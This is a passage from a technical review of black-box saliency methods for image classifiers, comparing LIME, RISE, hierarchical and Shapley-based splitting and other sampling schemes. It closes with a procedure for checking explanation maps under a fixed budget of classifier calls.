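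The study therefore supports its title's claim that regions and smoothing matter more than the choice of method, as long as there are enough masks. With 50 random masks, the choice of calculation mattered more than regions or smoothing. Replacing single removal with thousands of random masks also mattered more than either, adding about 12 points.

Other studies also found that results depend on the number of queries. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied this number on 100 ImageNet photographs and found that RISE's deletion score was less stable than that of HSIC, a method that measures the statistical dependence between a region's visibility and the class score. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports that its method gave better results than RISE with half of RISE's 8,000 queries. The ranking of methods may therefore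 change with the number of queries.

### What could explain the 2018 gap?

Pihlgren and Främling found that SLIC superpixels did better than RISE's grid when both had soft edges and about the same number of regions. This weakens Petsiuk and colleagues' original explanation that superpixels caused LIME's lower scores.

LIME's smaller mask budget may account for a small part of the gap. In the 2018 benchmark, the difference between insertion and deletion scores was about 8% lower for LIME than for RISE on ResNet50, and 9% lower on VGG16. In Pihlgren and Främling's experiment, increasing LIME's budget from 400 random masks to several thousand raised its SRG by 7%. LIME already had 1,000 masks in 2018, so giving it as many as RISE would probably have helped less.

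Smoother maps may account for more of the gap. Scoring each pixel separately raised LIME's average SRG by about 5% with SLIC and 11% with the bilinear grid. Together, a larger budget and smoother maps could plausibly close a gap of 8% or 9% without any change to LIME's linear model. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different baselines, and the 2018 deletion and insertion tests also used different baselines from each other.

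The particular superpixels LIME used could still have lowered its scores. The LIME package's default segmentation method is Quickshift, which Pihlgren and Främling didn't test. On Telnoff and colleagues' scanned documents, Quickshift's ranking was barely better than a random one, while SLIC's was clearly better. The best way to tell these possible causes apart would be to repeat the 2018 benchmark with equal budgets and baselines, then change LIME's segments and edges one at a time.

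### Beyond 49 regions and older networks

Pihlgren and Främling used about 49 regions in all their tests, so their results don't show which calculation works better with many more, smaller regions. The noise rule suggests that this depends on the number of masks. With 400 regions, even 1,000 masks would make LIME less noisy than averaging only if its linear model explained more than 40% of the variance. It may explain less, and LIME's advantage at moderate mask counts could then disappear.

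They also left out RISE's random shifts because the other calculations need regions that stay in place, so the released version of RISE might do better than the version they tested.

Their tables also average over settings that few people would combine. The SLIC figures include single removal, 50 random masks and thousands of random masks, so the average gain of 1.0 to 2.4 points may differ from the gain with the number of masks someone actually uses.

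All three networks were older convolutional models. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods, including LIME and RISE, on eight networks, from convolutional ones to several kinds of transformer. They found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks didn't reliably carry over to transformers. *HiLRP* (2026), which covers 14 methods and 10 architectures, reports that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformer.

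Both papers also criticise a common measure called faithfulness correlation, which hides random sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in the class score matches the total importance of those pixels. Nishankar and colleagues found that it did little to separate the methods, and *HiLRP* could not distinguish the measure's results from noise. A small lead for LIME or RISE on this measure would therefore be weak evidence that its maps are more faithful.

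RISE's advantage over Grad-CAM in the 2018 benchmark doesn't hold for every kind of image. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* found that, for photographs of manufactured products, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on convolutional networks and on the transformer Swin-Tiny with all three grids tested.

Some recent papers no longer compare LIME and RISE directly. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) included RISE but not LIME among their baselines for image classification. They report that methods that search for the best order of regions did much better than RISE and the other methods that don't search. Greedy search, one of the search methods, repeatedly adds the region that most improves the explanation's score. With 64 superpixels, it needed about 4,100 queries per image, a number similar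 to RISE's.

This lead arises partly because, in the main experiments, the search chose regions by how much they restored the class score, which insertion also measures. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, went further and trained a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. Their main comparison included neither LIME nor RISE. Such methods can be faithful, but a high score on a measure they optimise is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score from a method that never used that measure.

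## Can better regions or sampling ease the trade-off?

A finer grid also divides background that has no effect on the class score. If most calls to the classifier tested the parts of the image that affect the score, a map could show those parts in more detail with the same number of calls.

### Coarse regions first

Suppose a 4 × 4 grid divides a 224 × 224 image into 16 regions, and hiding them one at a time shows that three affect the class score. Splitting each of those three into 16 gives 48 smaller regions, each 14 pixels wide. Including one call for the intact image, the two stages take 16 + 48 + 1 = 65 classifier calls, compared with 256 + 1 = 257 for a uniform grid of 14-pixel cells.

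Splitting can save much less with random masks, because the number of masks LIME needs depends mainly on how many regions the evidence covers. If the evidence fills all three coarse regions, it covers 48 small regions on either grid. With the effect and noise assumed earlier for the 112-pixel object, LIME would need about 48² + 64 = 2,368 masks with splitting and 48² + 256 = 2,560 without. If the evidence fills only six of the small regions, LIME would need about 100 masks with splitting and 292 without, so splitting saves about two thirds.

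Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, used this idea in a method called hierarchical perturbation, or HiPe:

1. Cover the image with overlapping square blocks, and replace one block at a time with its own average colour.
2. If the class score falls, add the drop to the importance of the block's pixels. Ignore any rise.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest importance in the map so far.
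4. Halve the block size, and test only blocks that contain a pixel at or above the threshold.
5. Repeat until the blocks reach a minimum size or none passes the threshold.

The published formula divides a 224 × 224 image into blocks 56, 28 and 14 pixels wide. Testing all of them would take 49 + 225 + 961 = 1,235 classifier calls, but the threshold should rule out most of the small blocks when the evidence is confined to a small area.

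Cooper and colleagues compared HiPe with RISE on a ResNet50 network and two collections of everyday photographs, VOC and COCO.

| | HiPe, VOC | RISE, VOC | HiPe, COCO | RISE, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 0.95 | 23.61 | 0.94 | 25.87 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Pointing | 85.6% | 88.9% | 54.6% | 55.6% |

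HiPe did better than RISE on insertion and worse on deletion by about the same amount, so the two were roughly equal in quality. HiPe was about 25 times as fast, but RISE ran with its default of 8,000 masks. If time is proportional to the number of classifier calls, HiPe made about 300. Pihlgren and Främling's version of RISE kept about 90% of its SRG with 400 masks instead of thousands, so RISE could probably have closed much of the speed gap with a small loss of quality.

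HiPe has no random elements, so two runs give identical maps, even if the first stage chose the wrong regions.

### Evidence that the coarse stage misses

Like the sliding grey square, HiPe's first stage can miss duplicated evidence. If the bird's head and wing lie in different coarse blocks, both get an importance of zero. HiPe then never examines them more closely if another part of the image has an effect.

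Weak evidence spread over many regions can also disappear. Suppose hiding any one of eight coarse regions lowers the score by 0.05, and hiding a ninth lowers it by 0.30. The threshold is then 0.15, so only the ninth region goes on to the next stage. If their effects add up, hiding the other eight together lowers the score by 0.40, more than hiding the ninth does.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that HiPe can't detect when the combined effect of two separate features is greater than the sum of their individual effects. They note that RISE can do so with enough masks.

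Showing each coarse region alone, with everything else hidden, would reveal the bird's duplicated evidence, because the head alone gives a score of 0.9 and so does the wing. With 16 regions, this takes 16 more classifier calls. But if the classifier needs any two of four parts, hiding one part at a time would miss all four because the remaining parts are enough for the full score. Showing one part at a time would also miss them because one part isn't enough.

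CoPAIR, by Gu and colleagues, finds a starting set of regions for a longer search. It merges small regions into coarse groups, shows each group alone, keeps the best few and then tests every pair of them. If it keeps six of 16 groups, this takes 16 + 15 = 31 calls to the classifier. CoPAIR can still miss the two-of-four case, because parts that have no effect when shown alone have no advantage in reaching the best six.

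Random masks are a safer first stage. Under the earlier assumptions, the typical error in a LIME weight would be about 0.03 with 16 regions and 200 masks. The bird's head and wing would each have a weight of 0.4, so both would clearly stand out.

### Splitting by Shapley value

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, also split regions step by step, but they test each half both with and without the other half. If a region consists of halves A and B, the value of A is

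½ · [f(A) − f(neither)] + ½ · [f(A and B) − f(B)],

where f(A) is the class score when only A is visible. If A contains the bird's head and B the wing, A's value is ½ · (0.9 − 0.1) + ½ · (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.4. B also gets 0.4, so the first split finds both, and the two values add up to the full effect of 0.8.

The halves come from a binary partition tree, which the program builds from the bottom up. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions for which

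(colour range)² · area · √perimeter

is smallest, until one region covers the whole image. The colour range measures how much the colours vary within the merged region. The explanation then works down the tree, each time splitting the region with the largest total value.

Each split takes two calls, but the method then has to score the parts of A with B visible and with B hidden, and the parts of B with A visible and with A hidden. The total number of calls therefore roughly quadruples with each level of the tree. Apart from the calls for the intact and fully hidden images, a complete tree takes 2 calls for two regions, 10 for four, 42 for eight, 170 for 16 and 43,690 for 256. Splitting only the most valuable regions avoids most of these calls. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) also explores a nested division of the image and reports an exponential gain in speed over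 popular SHAP methods.

The ShapBPT experiments gave each method the same number of classifier calls (100, 500 or 1,000). One competitor, SHAP's Partition Explainer, uses the same calculation but divides the image by halving rectangles, whatever the image shows. For ResNet50 on 574 ImageNet photographs, Partition Explainer did slightly better on insertion and ShapBPT did better on deletion. ShapBPT had a clearer advantage in overlap with human outlines, but this overlap doesn't measure faithfulness. On the transformer SwinViT, ShapBPT did best on every measure.

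In another experiment, Rashid and colleagues replaced the classifier with a formula that returns the visible share of the object's pixels. ShapBPT beat the rectangles at every budget. Because the evidence is known exactly, a better map is more faithful to it. But the evidence has the same outline as the object and involves no interactions between pixels, which suits ShapBPT's tree because it follows edges in the image.

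The comparison with LIME is less fair. LIME used one superpixel for every five calls, which came to 200 superpixels at the largest budget. Rashid and colleagues had already found that its maps lose contrast at that number. A LIME run with 50 superpixels would have been a stronger baseline.

Twenty people also ranked four kinds of map by how well each helped them understand the prediction. They put ShapBPT first in 51% of cases, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangles in 6%.

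A tree based on colour can still merge an object with a background of similar colour. SAM's outlines might help, but ShapBPT needs nested regions, which SAM doesn't guarantee. *H-SPAM* (Walther, Giraud and Clément, 2026) uses SAM's outlines to build superpixels that do nest. Its tests measure segmentation quality, so we don't know whether these superpixels improve explanations.

### Five segment sizes in one map

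Another approach uses several region sizes together from the start. *MFPP* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) runs SLIC five times on each image, with 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 segments. Each mask hides random segments from one of the five divisions, and RISE's averaging combines all the masks into one map. The method discards no regions along the way, so it can't lose evidence at an early stage.

How much detail this adds depends on the evidence. Suppose a cue is small enough to fit inside one segment at every size, and showing it raises the class score by 0.8. The segment containing the cue then has the same large effect in all five divisions, so the map is highest where those five segments overlap. That area is no larger than the smallest segment, which is about 8 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image.

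Large objects benefit less, because each segment's effect shrinks as the segments get smaller. The coarse divisions then dominate the map, and the finest one adds little but noise. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as they added divisions.

They measured only the pointing score, which compares maps with human boxes.

| Method | Masks, VGG16 | VOC, VGG16 | COCO, VGG16 | Masks, ResNet50 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, ResNet50 |
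|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 4,000 | 86.4% | 51.1% | 8,000 | 86.6% | 54.4% |
| MFPP, fast version | 4,000 | 86.1% | 50.6% | 4,000 | 88.7% | 54.5% |
| MFPP, full version | 20,000 | 87.0% | 52.0% | 20,000 | 89.1% | 56.4% |

On VGG16, the fast version of MFPP did slightly worse than RISE with the same number of masks. On ResNet50, it did better on VOC with half as many masks, but it would no longer be ahead if RISE's score were the 88.9% that Cooper and colleagues quote for the same network and dataset. The full version always did better than RISE, but it used 2.5 to 5 times as many masks. These results don't show that mixing segment sizes gives more detail for the same number of classifier calls.

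*Explaining Black-box Model Predictions via Two-level Nested Feature Attributions with Consistency Property* (2024) fits one linear model to coarse features and another to fine ones, and constrains the two to be consistent. The steadier coarse weights can then limit errors in the fine ones. The method needs masks at both levels, so a fair test would give ordinary LIME the same total number of masks.

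### Irregular cells for RISE

Sakowicz changed the shape of RISE's regions instead of their size. His variant, VRISE, scatters random points over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest one, which produces a pattern of irregular polygons called a Voronoi mesh. VRISE shows or hides each polygon at random, blurs the edges and averages the class scores as RISE does. It replaces RISE's random shifts with many different meshes, so no single set of boundaries shows up in the map.

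Hiding neighbouring pixels together blurs the explanation. Irregular cells make this blur more even across directions, but don't remove it. With RISE's 32-pixel squares, two pixels 16 pixels apart share a cell 50% of the time if they lie in the same row, but only 42% of the time if they lie on a diagonal, so RISE spreads evidence further along rows and columns. Averaged over many random meshes of irregular cells, the blur is the same in every direction, but its width still depends on the size of the cells.

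As expected, Sakowicz found a modest improvement in insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet photographs at every mesh density he tested. Pointing scores improved only with large cells. The improvement was greater for images with several objects of the same class, where a large square is likely to cover parts of two objects.

He also made sure that no mask hides or shows the entire image. This matters only at extreme settings, such as 16 cells with a keep probability of 0.125, where it saves about one call in eight.

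### Masks that show more of the image

Changing the masks can also help, even with the same regions. If a classifier needs at least 70% of an object to be visible and the object covers 49 regions, only about 2 in 1,000 of LIME's default masks show enough of it, and the class score stays near zero for the rest.

In their stratified sampling, Rashid and colleagues draw a new keep probability for each mask, uniformly between 0 and 1, and leave each superpixel visible with that probability. This makes every possible number of visible superpixels equally likely, as in the original LIME paper. About 300 masks in 1,000 would then show enough of the 49-region object.

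The researchers then correct for having drawn these masks more often than LIME would. If i of d superpixels are visible, they multiply the mask's usual weight by

(d + 1) · C(d, i) / 2^d,

where C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose i superpixels from d. With 50 superpixels, this factor is about 12,000 times smaller for a mask that shows 40 of them than for one that shows 25. LIME's kernel favours the fuller mask, but only by a factor of about 1.8. The fit therefore gives almost no weight to the nearly complete images that the new sampling was meant to supply.

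Without a ridge penalty, the correction makes stratified LIME converge to the same weights as ordinary LIME as the number of masks grows without limit, so any gain must come from how the fit behaves with a limited number of masks.

On the 150 photographs that Rashid and colleagues used, stratified sampling covered a wider range of class scores, and it produced weights that varied more between superpixels and a higher average R². For the hyena photograph, the maps from stratified sampling marked the same area with 200 superpixels as with 50.

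Noise could explain some of the greater variation. The correction gives most masks little weight, so 1,000 stratified masks carry about as much information as 250 equally weighted masks when there are 50 superpixels, and about 125 when there are 200. A model with 200 weights can easily overfit so little data, which would raise both R² and the variation between weights. The consistent hyena maps, each an average of ten runs, suggest that noise isn't the whole explanation. Deletion and insertion scores would have helped settle this, but the researchers didn't report any.

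Leaving out the correction would give nearly complete images a real influence on the fit. The weights would then measure something different from ordinary LIME's, closer to the effect of removing only a little of the original image. Rashid and colleagues mention this option but leave it for future work.

### Sampling for variance or for the best set

Sobol-based attribution, the method in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, scores a region by how much of the variation in the class score involves it. To estimate this, a program draws a random mask, redraws only region j, and compares the two class scores. The total Sobol index of region j is

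T_j = average of (f(z) − f(z with region j redrawn))² / (2 · variance of f).

With on–off masks and p = 0.5, the dog example gives 0.82 for the head, 0.18 for the body and 0.01 for the grass. LIME's weights were 0.55, 0.25 and 0.05. The regions rank in the same order, but squaring the differences makes small effects look much smaller. Squaring also removes the sign, so the index alone doesn't show whether a region supports the class or counts against it.

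A region with no effect gets an importance of exactly zero even with few masks, because redrawing it never changes the model's score. In LIME and RISE, noise usually gives such a region a small nonzero importance. This method's disadvantage is that each pair of scores tests only one region. With n starting masks and d regions, the estimate takes n · (d + 1) model calls, so 2,000 calls and 49 regions allow only 40 starting masks. Half of the redraws leave the region unchanged, so each region's importance depends on only about 20 comparisons in which it changes.

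The method's lead over RISE with half as many queries would probably be similar if both had 4,000, because RISE gains little from masks beyond the first few thousand.

Other methods use earlier results to choose later masks. Vasu and Long (2020), in *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations*, adjust the sampling over several rounds. TRACE, the second method from Gu and colleagues, searches for the best set of exactly k regions. It tests random sets of that size, keeps those with the highest class scores, and makes their regions more likely to be chosen in the next round.

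TRACE's budget is the number of rounds times the number of sets per round, and the user can keep it fixed as the regions get smaller. But more regions also mean more possible sets, so a fixed budget doesn't guarantee an equally good result. Gu and colleagues report that starting a search from the sets found by CoPAIR or TRACE gave more faithful rankings than the search alone, even when they counted the calls used to find the starting set. The search optimises what insertion measures, so the insertion results may overstate this gain.

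### A procedure for a fixed budget

Maps from all of these methods still need to be checked. The following procedure uses part of the budget to test whether a finding depends on the random masks, the region size or the baseline.

1. **Choose d.** Make the regions about as wide as the smallest cue that would matter. For a square image, d is about (image width / cue width)².
2. **Run twice.** Keep the regions the same but change the random seed.
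3. **Check R² for LIME.** Use each run's linear model to predict the class scores from the other run. This tests for overfitting without extra calls.
4. **Change the region size.** Repeat with about half and twice as many regions.
5. **Change the baseline.** Choose one that would also remove the suspected evidence.
6. **Compare areas.** Treat a finding as reliable only if it appears in every run.

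Suppose a user can call a classifier 2,000 times to explain why it labelled a 224 × 224 photograph "wolf". The smallest cue of interest is a patch of the face about 32 pixels wide, so d is (224 / 32)² = 49. The user runs LIME with SLIC superpixels, p = 0.5 and equal weights for all masks.

The first map highlights the face, the snow and a branch. The user outlines these three areas before looking at any other run, because choosing them afterwards would favour areas where the runs agree by chance. To compare maps with different regions, the user spreads each region's weight evenly over its pixels, then adds up the pixel weights in each area. The results below are invented.

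| Run | Calls | Face | Snow | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 regions, grey | 400 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 49 regions, grey, new seed | 400 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 25 regions, grey | 200 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 100 regions, grey | 500 | 0.28 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| 49 regions, blur | 400 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The first model has an R² of 0.56 on its own masks and 0.43 on the second run's masks. The drop shows some overfitting, but the model still predicts much of the variation. An R² near zero on the new masks would mean that the weights were mostly noise or that the parts interacted too strongly for a linear model.

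If the part of the class score that the model can't explain has a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical error in a single weight is about 0.01 in the first two runs. The branch covers two regions, so its total has an error of about 0.015. Its first result of 0.04 looked like a real effect, but it disappeared when the seed changed. The face stands out in all five runs, so the user can treat it as reliable.

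The snow passes every test except the change of baseline. The classifier may still rely on it, because blurred snow is still white and may still look like snow. The blur broke the rule in step 5, and the user has 100 calls left for a better test.

The user could replace the snow with 20 different patches of grass or bare earth. Blücher and colleagues found that foreign content can lower the class score wherever it appears, so the user should also paste the same 20 patches over an equally large area of ordinary background. Suppose the average score falls from 0.90 to 0.55 when the patches cover the snow, but only to 0.82 when they cover the other area. The snow then matters to this prediction, and the blur run didn't show this because blurring hadn't removed the evidence.

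The same plan works for RISE with 5 × 5, 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 grids, but RISE has no R² to check. At budgets this small, the program should divide each pixel's total score by the number of masks that actually show that pixel. The user should compare each area with the rest of the same map, because the zero point changes with the baseline.

If the smallest cue were 14 pixels wide, d would be 256, and each of the five runs would have too few masks. The user could instead start with 49 regions, split the few that stand out with both seeds, and use the remaining calls on those. This would show more detail inside those regions but could not rule out small cues elsewhere.
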